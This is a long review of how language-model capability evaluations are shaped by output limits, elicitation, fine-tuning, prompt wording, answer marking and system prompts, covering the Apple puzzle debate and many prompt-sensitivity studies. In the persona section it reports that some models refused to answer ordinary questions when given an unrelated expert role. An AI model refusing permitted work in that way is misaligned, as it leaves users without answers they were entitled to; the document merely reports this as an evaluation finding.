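In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an argument from failure that reached *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
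| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked them. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

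On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as those with it, or better. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model scored nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Two other results suggested that length wasn't the only problem. The models' reasoning became shorter near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

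Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits the limit, but a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which doesn't. The original experiments went beyond 12 disks. River Crossing had a worse flaw, because the models' failures included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

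Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy but admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is a textbook exercise, and writing it shows that a model can give the method, which is different from carrying out hundreds of moves without error. Whether it counts as solving the puzzle depends on whether the allowed setups include programs. Shojaee and colleagues exclude them because they want to test the reasoning itself, as a maths teacher might ban software from an exam on integration.

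The output limit also doesn't explain the main result. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed at fewer than nine disks, where a full answer fits well within the limit. He suggests that they stopped early even though they had room to continue, and points to a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. They write that the larger crossings need a boat for four, which indirectly concedes the point. Their best reply is that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and a model that makes an illegal move there hasn't simply stopped to save space. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

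Later tests supported parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still had trouble at about eight disks, so the length of a single reply wasn't the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four but did poorly with five pairs and a boat for three. The second puzzle is much smaller but leaves far less room for error. Each result rests on ten attempts.

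Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation of the collapse. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for choosing each move, and labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as before. They argue that small errors in the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier tokens, build up until one produces a wrong token. Their formula for the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

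$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the gamma function and its incomplete version, $r$ is a rate of noise, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If $q = 2$, this simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With an illustrative $r$ of 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a chart this looks like a sudden loss of ability, but the underlying noise rate is the same throughout.

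The formula fitted nearly all of the eight tasks. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt imposed a fixed method. A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right. Shojaee and colleagues could also reply that failing to follow a supplied rule is the limitation they reported.

Stronger models got much further before failing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it couldn't reason first, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 with thinking more than 2,100. If errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing from 69 to 693.

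*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a scaffold that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, samples several answers for each move, and accepts an answer once it has a large enough lead in votes. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Because the software divides the work and counts the votes, this doesn't show that a model could do the same in one reply. But it does show that errors in a long reply need not limit what people can build from these models.

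The Apple result still supports the narrower claim that the models of early 2025 usually failed at around eight disks when they had to write out every move without tools. Those failures were always weak evidence of a fundamental barrier, and the later results are strong evidence against one.

### How far an API user can defend the premise

An API user can never prove that no better setup exists, because there are too many possible prompts to try and the best one may be hard to guess. Raju and Netrapalli improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiplication by telling it to turn the numbers into polynomials, which in effect labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. An evaluator who had tried ten ordinary wordings would probably have missed the polynomial prompt.

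Repeating the same prompt doesn't solve the problem. Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of seven questions it had failed and got no correct answers. From the 70 attempts combined, they calculated with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt was at most about 4%. For any single question, ten failures only rule out success rates above about 26%. More importantly, both figures apply to one prompt and one version of the model. A month later, the endpoint with the same name answered 67 of the 68 questions in that part of the test correctly.

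Testing every combination of prompt and settings quickly becomes expensive. OpenAI's *Deployment checklist* treats reasoning effort and a "pro" mode, which applies more computation to each answer, as independent settings. With five prompts, six effort levels, two modes and two interfaces, an evaluator would have 120 setups to test. Running each setup once on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond would take 23,760 calls.

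Reporting the best of these results would also overstate the model's ability. If 20 setups are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose the setup on one set of questions and report its score on another.

Still, if people could blame every failure on poor elicitation, no test would ever count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators can check how plausible it is that their setup elicited the ability they are testing. One good check is to run an easier version of the task through the same setup. Apple's puzzles included this check. A model that solves five disks has understood the rules and the answer format, so neither can explain why it fails at eight. Reading the failed replies also helps to distinguish cut-off answers and refusals from wrong moves. If several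 quite different setups then reach about the same score, it becomes fairly credible that they elicited the ability, especially on a simple test. This is less credible for agents, where tools and memory matter more.

The evaluator can also make a weaker claim, such as "We could not get this model above 20% with these six setups." This claim doesn't assume that the six setups were enough to show what the model can do, and other researchers can use it to decide what to try next. Simpson and colleagues take this approach with some very low GPT-5.4 scores that they trace to a prompt format. They write that nobody should treat those scores as estimates of capability without a broader search over prompts.

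### Fine-tuning as a check

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on a modest number of worked examples of the task, then tests it on new ones. Because fine-tuning adjusts the weights directly towards correct answers instead of relying on the right wording, it can reveal abilities that no prompt has brought out, whether or not refusals were hiding them.

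It can be hard to tell whether a model already had an ability or gained it from fine-tuning. A few dozen examples can teach a model to answer in the right format, or to stop refusing, but they can hardly teach it organic chemistry. If its chemistry score jumps from 20% to 70% after so little training, it almost certainly had most of that ability already. With 100,000 examples, this inference would be much weaker. Giving the same training to a weaker model is a useful control. If that model improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill. A model that still fails after fine-tuning may have been trained badly, but its failure is much better evidence of inability than a failed prompt.

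Ku ran a related experiment on a small open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B. He left the original model unchanged and fine-tuned a copy to score reasoning, using 209 LSAT questions with official explanations. The original model then answered each of the 77 test questions five times, and the copy picked the answer with the best reasoning. Accuracy rose from 51.9% for a single attempt to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for a majority vote. This means that on some questions the model had reached the right answer in only one or two of its five attempts, and the copy could recognise the better reasoning. The gain was nine questions, so its size is very uncertain.

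Most users of a closed model can't run either experiment. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a provider willing to do the training. A provider that sells fine-tuning decides which models to offer, which examples to accept and how the training works, so an outsider who sees no improvement can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the fine-tuning was poor. Ku's method requires the model's full reasoning, and the APIs for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries of it.

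## How wording and format change a score

An outsider who can't fine-tune a closed model has to rely on prompts. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices that don't change the task, such as whether to write "Question:" or "QUESTION -", whether to letter or number the options, and whether to say "Select the correct answer" or "Choose the best response". Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the prompt changes but the task doesn't.

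The best-known studies found that wording and format had very large effects on scores, mostly for small open-weight models. Later work traced much of this to how researchers graded the replies. Some large effects remain on recent closed models, and better grading wouldn't remove them.

### Three measures

Suppose an evaluator runs the same test with $n$ templates and gets the scores $A_1, \dots, A_n$. The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst scores:

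$$\text{spread} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i$$

The standard deviation across templates measures how far a score typically is from the average. If five templates score 70%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 90%, the spread is 20 points and the standard deviation is 6.3 points. A single bad template can make the spread very large, so the standard deviation is usually a better guide to how much an ordinary choice of template changes the score.

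The spread also grows with the number of templates, even when the templates make no difference. If each score has independent random noise of 1 point, the spread will average about 3.3 points for 12 equally good templates and about 4.1 for 30.

The flip rate is the share of questions whose mark changes at least once across the templates. (Some researchers count changed answers instead of changed marks.) The flip rate can be high even when the average score hardly moves. Suppose two templates both score 80% on 100 questions. The flip rate is zero if the model fails the same 20 questions each time, but 40% if it fails a completely different 20. For two templates with scores $a$ and $b$, the flip rate lies between $|a-b|$ and the smaller of $a+b$ and $2-a-b$.

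*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested Llama 3 70B on medical records and found that prompts with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how often rewording them changed the model's answer.

### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches through prompt formats with the same meaning. It treats a format as a series of fields such as "Passage: [text]", each with a label, a separator and a slot for the text. The program can change the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering style, but not the words. The prompts were few-shot, meaning they contained worked examples of the task before the real question.

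Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 calls. FormatSpread avoids most of them. It uses half its calls to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. To find the best, it keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. The search therefore soon drops poor formats and tests good ones on more questions. With 51,200 calls, FormatSpread's estimate came within 1 point of the true spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats, compared with 4 points when the calls were divided evenly among the formats. FormatSpread needs only the model's replies, so it also works through an API.

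Sclar and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), two versions of Falcon-7B, and one closed model, GPT-3.5, on 53 tasks. Their most cited result, a spread of 76 points between formats for LLaMA-2-13B, was an extreme case. The median spread was 7.5 points with ten formats per task. For GPT-3.5, across 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

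In one task, the model had to sort a short passage into one of four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels. Such effects had no obvious pattern. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance.

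The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers marked the replies. For most of their results, they took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. GPT-3.5's API didn't return the probabilities they needed, so they checked whether the start of its reply matched the expected answer. Across their tasks, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points with this matching rule, compared with 11% when they used probabilities.

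### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. They kept the questions and worked examples the same and varied only the character between one example and the next, using 30 options such as a new line, a comma and a question mark. They tested four open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and on two tests of science and common sense. The spreads, in percentage points, were:

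| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The claim that one character can move a score by about 30 points comes from the largest MMLU spread among these models. But the same models were much steadier on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Qwen2.5-7B had a spread of 23.5 points on one test and under 2 on another, so no single number describes how sensitive a model is. Larger models weren't reliably steadier, since the 70-billion-weight Llama had the largest spread in the table.

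Su and colleagues also ran one closed model, GPT-4o, on MMLU. Its score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an "@", a spread of 45.6 points. Most of this gap comes from two separators, the question mark and the colon. Without them, the scores range from 61.0% to 78.6%, and the spread of 17.6 points is similar to the open models' spreads.

Even that figure is uncertain. GPT-4o's API didn't give the researchers the probabilities they used for the open models, so they extracted its answers from the text of its replies. The original extraction rule failed, so they wrote another that looks for a letter at the start of the reply or just after a word such as "answer" or "option". A reply such as "It must be B" would get no credit, even if B were correct. If some separators made GPT-4o phrase its answers differently, part of the spread comes from the extraction rule.

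The 30 prompts also may not all mean the same thing. A question mark is an odd way to separate two examples, and it may leave it unclear where one ends and the next begins. Telling the model which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%, which suggests that this confusion was part of the problem. Few evaluators would choose a question mark, but a more natural separator can also lower the score. GPT-4o scored 67.1% with a new line, 11 points below its best.

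### A mathematical account

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026), the explanation starts from how a model represents a prompt. As a prompt passes through the model's layers, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ be the probability of the correct answer $y$. If the hidden states are close together, then approximately

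$$|\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)| \le \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the answer's log probability changes with the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. If either were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give the answer nearly the same probability.

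Liu and Chu found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the product of the two factors stayed large. They had expected a model to bring such prompts together, as an image classifier does with pictures of cats.

The probabilities can be similar even when the upper limit on their difference is large. The approximation is also least reliable when the hidden states are far apart. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chu made the two hidden states identical at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. They tested only models with up to 4 billion weights.

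### How much comes from the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from how the answers were marked. They tested four small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the original prompts into 12 templates, which differed in their instructions, whether they lettered or numbered the options, and how they asked for the answer.

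The researchers then scored the results in two ways. On multiple-choice tests, the traditional method was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer without having the model write a reply. The other method used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the full reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

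On ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring gave Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Gemma-2 was therefore answering about nine in ten questions correctly with every template, even the one for which log-likelihood scoring gave 25%, no better than random guessing.

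The wording of the templates may explain this. One includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the probability that it starts with "A" or "B" is tiny and is little evidence of which option it would choose.

Hua and colleagues also measured whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. For two templates and $K$ models, Spearman's rank correlation is

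$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_K^2)}{K^3 - K}$$

where model $k$ moves $d_k$ places from one template's ranking to the other's. The correlation equals 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The averages over all pairs of templates were:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Traditional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
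| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, the models' ranking went from fairly unstable to almost fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, it stayed unstable even with the judge, possibly because four small models score close together on such a hard test.

Older models showed the same pattern. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to under 2 when the judge did the marking. At least part of the older models' prompt sensitivity seems to have come from the marking, so it is hard to argue that the sensitivity was real in 2023 and has since disappeared in newer models.

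For small open models, there is strong evidence that using a judge instead of log-likelihood scoring reduces measured prompt sensitivity. But the three closed models had no log-likelihood scores on the multiple-choice tests, so the experiment shows only that they were stable with the judge, not how much the judge reduced their sensitivity. Switching to the judge also changed what was scored. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's first choice of token, while the judge reads a whole reply. That reply may include an explanation, and writing one could itself make the answers more consistent.

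A second limit is that the template can change whether the model gets a question right. To check the judge, the researchers had three people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the questions got the same mark every time, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. The answers were far from arbitrary, since random guessing would have given the same mark every time on only about 3% of questions. But poor extraction can't explain the changes, because people marked the answers.

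The paper also has an error in its numbers for Gemma-2 with the judge. It reports a standard deviation of half a point across 12 scores, so the best and worst can be at most about 2.5 points apart, but the range it gives is several times wider. The small standard deviation is more believable, because it also appears in a separate comparison of two judges.

Finally, Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates contained no worked examples, so their results can't show how much of the spread in scores in the few-shot experiments of Sclar and colleagues or Su and colleagues came from the marking.

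### Extraction rules and model judges

Evaluators usually can't use log-likelihood scoring on a closed model, so in practice they either use a rule to extract the answer from the text or have a model judge it.

A good scoring rule can make a judge unnecessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues got results as stable as the judge's with a rule that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same answer. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they used a rule that counts shared words. It gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the expected answer is "50 years", so a judge is much more useful for this kind of question.

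A model used as a judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini with two prompts that had the same meaning, each asking which of two responses was better. Changing the prompt reversed the judge's usual preference in 5 of 20 cases. An evaluator who uses a judge instead of an extraction rule may therefore replace one kind of prompt sensitivity with another.

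This danger is much smaller when the judge is given the correct answer, because deciding whether a reply chose option B depends much less on opinion than deciding which of two essays is better. On GPQA-Diamond, the agreement between Hua and colleagues' judge and the human markers was 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On NarrativeQA it was 0.67, but the human markers agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.69. On ARC-Challenge, the choice of judge made little difference except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 2 points when it judged itself and half a point when GPT-4o-mini judged it.

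For a multiple-choice test, a sensible compromise is to mark replies with a rule first and send only those it can't parse to a judge. It's also worth reading a sample of those replies by hand. If the rule can't parse 1% of replies under one template and 15% under another, much of the difference between the two scores probably comes from the marking.

### Three prompts for the LSAT

The prompt can have almost no effect on the score when the model is strong and its answers are marked well. Ku gave eight reasoning models the same law school admission questions under three prompts. The first only asked for the answer, the second gave the model an expert persona and a method for working through the options, and the third told it to reply with only a letter. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

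A non-significant difference doesn't show that two prompts are equally good, so Ku also used an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, here 2 points either way. The test assumes that the true difference is larger than this, and rejects that assumption only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 met this criterion in all nine of their comparisons.

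The two small models in the study passed none, although their averages were also fairly stable. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%. They failed because their results were too noisy. When Ku shuffled the answer options in another experiment, GPT-5 went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 5 of the 1,037 questions, and the DeepSeek model did so on 308. If $b$ questions change in one direction and $c$ in the other, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$, which is 0.2 points for GPT-5 and 1.7 for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's 90% interval therefore extends almost 3 points on each side, which is too wide to fit within the margin.

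GPT-5's result has a different weakness, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to show prompt sensitivity. GPT-5 got 12 questions wrong with the first prompt and 14 or 15 with each of the others. Even if it never missed the same question with two prompts, the flip rate between any two prompts could be at most about 3%. The 2-point margin, about 21 questions, is also generous for a model that makes so few errors. A prompt that raised GPT-5's errors from 12 to 30 would more than double its error rate but lower its score by only 1.7 points.

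Someone who wants GPT-5 to answer LSAT questions can use any of these prompts. Memorization probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5 also scored 98.7% with each of the three prompts on the 77 questions published after its training data ended. But the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of prompt would matter on a test where GPT-5 scored 60%.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, shows that scores can become sensitive to format as a task gets harder. He invented a fictional world, wrote the same facts as markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to find particular facts in documents of increasing length. Up to at least 64,000 tokens, the models found nearly every fact, and the format hardly mattered. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst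 formats. The format that worked best for one model could be the worst for another.

Length may be part of the reason, because the more elaborate formats used 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text for the same facts. A model near the limit of what it can handle would reach it sooner in these formats.

Very low scores can also hide sensitivity to format. When Eliav gave the models 80 or more rules to follow at once, no model followed every rule in any reply. The rate of perfect replies was therefore zero for every format, so the lack of spread doesn't show that the models were insensitive to format.

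### A legal test on which GPT-5.4 nearly always said yes

GPT-5.4 is newer than the GPT-5 that Ku tested, but Simpson and colleagues found a prompt that drastically lowered its score. They used LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. In one task, the model reads a contract clause and answers yes or no to whether it contains a covenant not to sue, a promise not to take the other party to court.

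LegalBench's standard few-shot prompt includes five or six worked examples. Given this prompt, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 98.7% of 154 clauses. The correct answer is yes for only about half of them, so its accuracy was 53.9%. Simpson and colleagues then removed the examples and gave the model only the rule, the clause and an instruction to answer yes or no. The share of yes answers fell to 45.5%, and accuracy on the same clauses rose to 92.9%.

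This is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the prompt changed what the model answered. Better marking couldn't have prevented it, since the answers were clear and a judge would have read each "yes" as a yes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.1% with the same examples, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.8%, so a general fault in the prompt doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low score. Someone who ran all three models with LegalBench's standard prompt would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was more than 40 points worse at this task. With the simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 was about 4 points behind the other two models' few-shot scores.

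GPT-5.4 showed the same bias towards yes on four other classification tasks, where its accuracy ranged from 36% to 67%. Simpson and colleagues tried the simpler prompt on only one task, so we don't know whether it would have helped on the others. The two prompts differed in their examples, but the simpler one also ended with a direct instruction to answer yes or no. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt was responsible, but not which part of it.

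This result is compatible with Ku's. All of Ku's prompts were instructions without worked examples, and all his models reasoned before they answered. His study is good evidence that rewording an instruction has little effect on a strong reasoning model's score when the test is easy for it. It doesn't cover prompts that include examples, which a model may imitate in ways the evaluator didn't intend.

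Advice meant to help a model can also lower its score. On 68 questions about an invented law for certifying spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven wrong by rejecting applicants who qualified. Simpson and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told it to check each exemption separately. The wrongful rejections fell to four, but the model now accepted 20 applicants who didn't qualify, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. This prompt changed more than the wording, because it added guidance about how to solve the task, but the result shows why a fix for one kind of error needs testing on questions the model already gets right.

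### Large effects on single questions

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) examined how results on individual questions can vary while the average score stays stable. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature 0. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

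On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the polite and the commanding prompt. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Over the whole test, such differences almost cancelled out. The ten largest gaps in one direction add up to about 3.2 questions and the ten largest in the other to about 4.0, so together these 20 gaps change the score on the 198-question test by only 0.4 points.

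The researchers picked the largest of 198 differences, so the true effects are probably somewhat smaller. But with 100 attempts per prompt, a gap of 60 points is far too large to be chance. Someone who tried both prompts on one of these questions could easily form a firm but false belief about whether politeness works.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of a particular template with a particular example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. Averages are often stable because a template that helps on some questions hurts on others, and most of the difference cancels out over a few hundred questions.

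Some flips are random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Ku's small model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 35% of the 1,037 questions, so many of its 308 changes after the shuffle were probably random. To measure the effect of changing a prompt, an evaluator therefore also has to measure how often answers change when the prompt stays the same.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested how changing the examples in a prompt affected recent closed models' judgments of whether portraits were real or generated. With different examples, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's answers changed, but 9.1% changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so most of the changes were random and the examples added only about 2 points. Fewer of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed with different examples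 (6.8%), but most of those changes came from the examples, since only 1.5% changed when they repeated the same prompt.

The flip rate also depends on the number of runs. Over six runs, 31.0% of GPT-5.5's answers changed at least once, compared with 11.4% over two. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable.

### Where to set the pass mark

With 100 attempts per question, an evaluator also has to decide when a question counts as solved. Meincke and colleagues tried three thresholds: a correct answer in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o solved about 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini was 0.5 points with the strictest threshold and 6.6 with the loosest.

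A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of meeting the strictest threshold, which requires 100 correct answers in a row. Whether this is a fair requirement depends on the use. A hospital that lets a model act without supervision may want something close to it, while a student who can ask several times and take the most common answer needs only a majority.

Meincke and colleagues report that at the strictest threshold, where a model must answer a question correctly in all 100 attempts, neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they set at 25%. That comparison is misleading because a random guesser gets 25% of single attempts right but has practically no chance of meeting this threshold on even one question. Meeting it on 30% of the questions is much better than guessing, though it's a poor result for anyone who needs reliable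 answers.

The threshold also changed how much the prompt seemed to matter. Without the standard prompt's instruction on how to format the answer, GPT-4o's score fell by 8.6 points at the strictest threshold and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1. When a majority of correct answers was enough, removing the instruction made no significant difference to either model. The models may have answered less consistently without it, but an extraction rule that misread one reply in a hundred would have much the same effect, because a single misread reply fails a question at the strictest threshold and hardly ever changes a majority.

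## System prompts written by the evaluator and by the provider

Most of the prompts in the experiments so far were part of the user's message. Evaluators and providers can also write system prompts, which are the text of the system message. Evaluators can change their own system prompt and measure the effect, but they can't remove one the provider has added, and they usually can't read it.

### Where a system prompt sits

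A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so the serving software has to join all the messages in a request into one text, with special markers that show where each message starts and what kind it is. The system prompt normally comes first.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the chat template that joins the messages, so anyone can inspect it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that the templates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models include a default system prompt, which applies when an evaluator doesn't send one. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have no default, and their developers recommend leaving the system prompt empty. The provider of a closed model assembles the text on its own machines, so outsiders don't see the result.

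Models learn in training to give the system prompt priority over the user's message; putting it first isn't enough. A provider can train a model on conversations with conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that limits it to cooking and a user who asks for tax advice, and reward the replies that follow the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI calls its ranking an instruction hierarchy. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.2 distinguishes system, developer and user instructions, which come roughly from OpenAI, whoever is calling the API, and the person using the application, respectively. On OpenAI's newer models, an evaluator's system prompt therefore ranks second, and a prompt added by OpenAI can outrank it.

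Since models learn this ranking from examples, they don't follow it perfectly, and some follow it more closely than others.

### Personas

Many system prompts give the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist". The Wharton group that compared polite and commanding prompts also tested whether roles improve accuracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, the researchers gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. The prompts told the model it was an expert in the subject, a different kind of expert, a layperson or a young child, and a baseline prompt gave it no role.

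Assigning an expert role did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the role matched the question. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Assigning the role of a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

The other two models may not have done better here. A model that answered like a toddler would get graduate physics wrong, so a model whose score didn't drop may have ignored the role. Some models also declined to answer when assigned the wrong kind of expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts at a question. If the grader marks refusals as wrong, the model can't reach a 60% success rate on such a question, however much it knows about it.

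An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge can therefore leave out the role, which probably won't raise the score and may cause refusals. A company that plans to deploy a model with a role should include that role in its evaluation, because any refusals would affect real users. Wharton's results don't show whether putting the role in the system prompt or the user's message makes a difference.

Dong and colleagues tested personas that described the user instead of the model. Their benchmark, IFEval++, extends IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words" or "no commas". They added nine variations of each prompt and gave a model credit only if it met the requirements in all ten. This scoring rule makes small differences look much larger. If the ten results are independent, a model that passes each version 95% of the time gets credit for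 60% of the cases, and one that passes 94% of the time gets credit for 54%.

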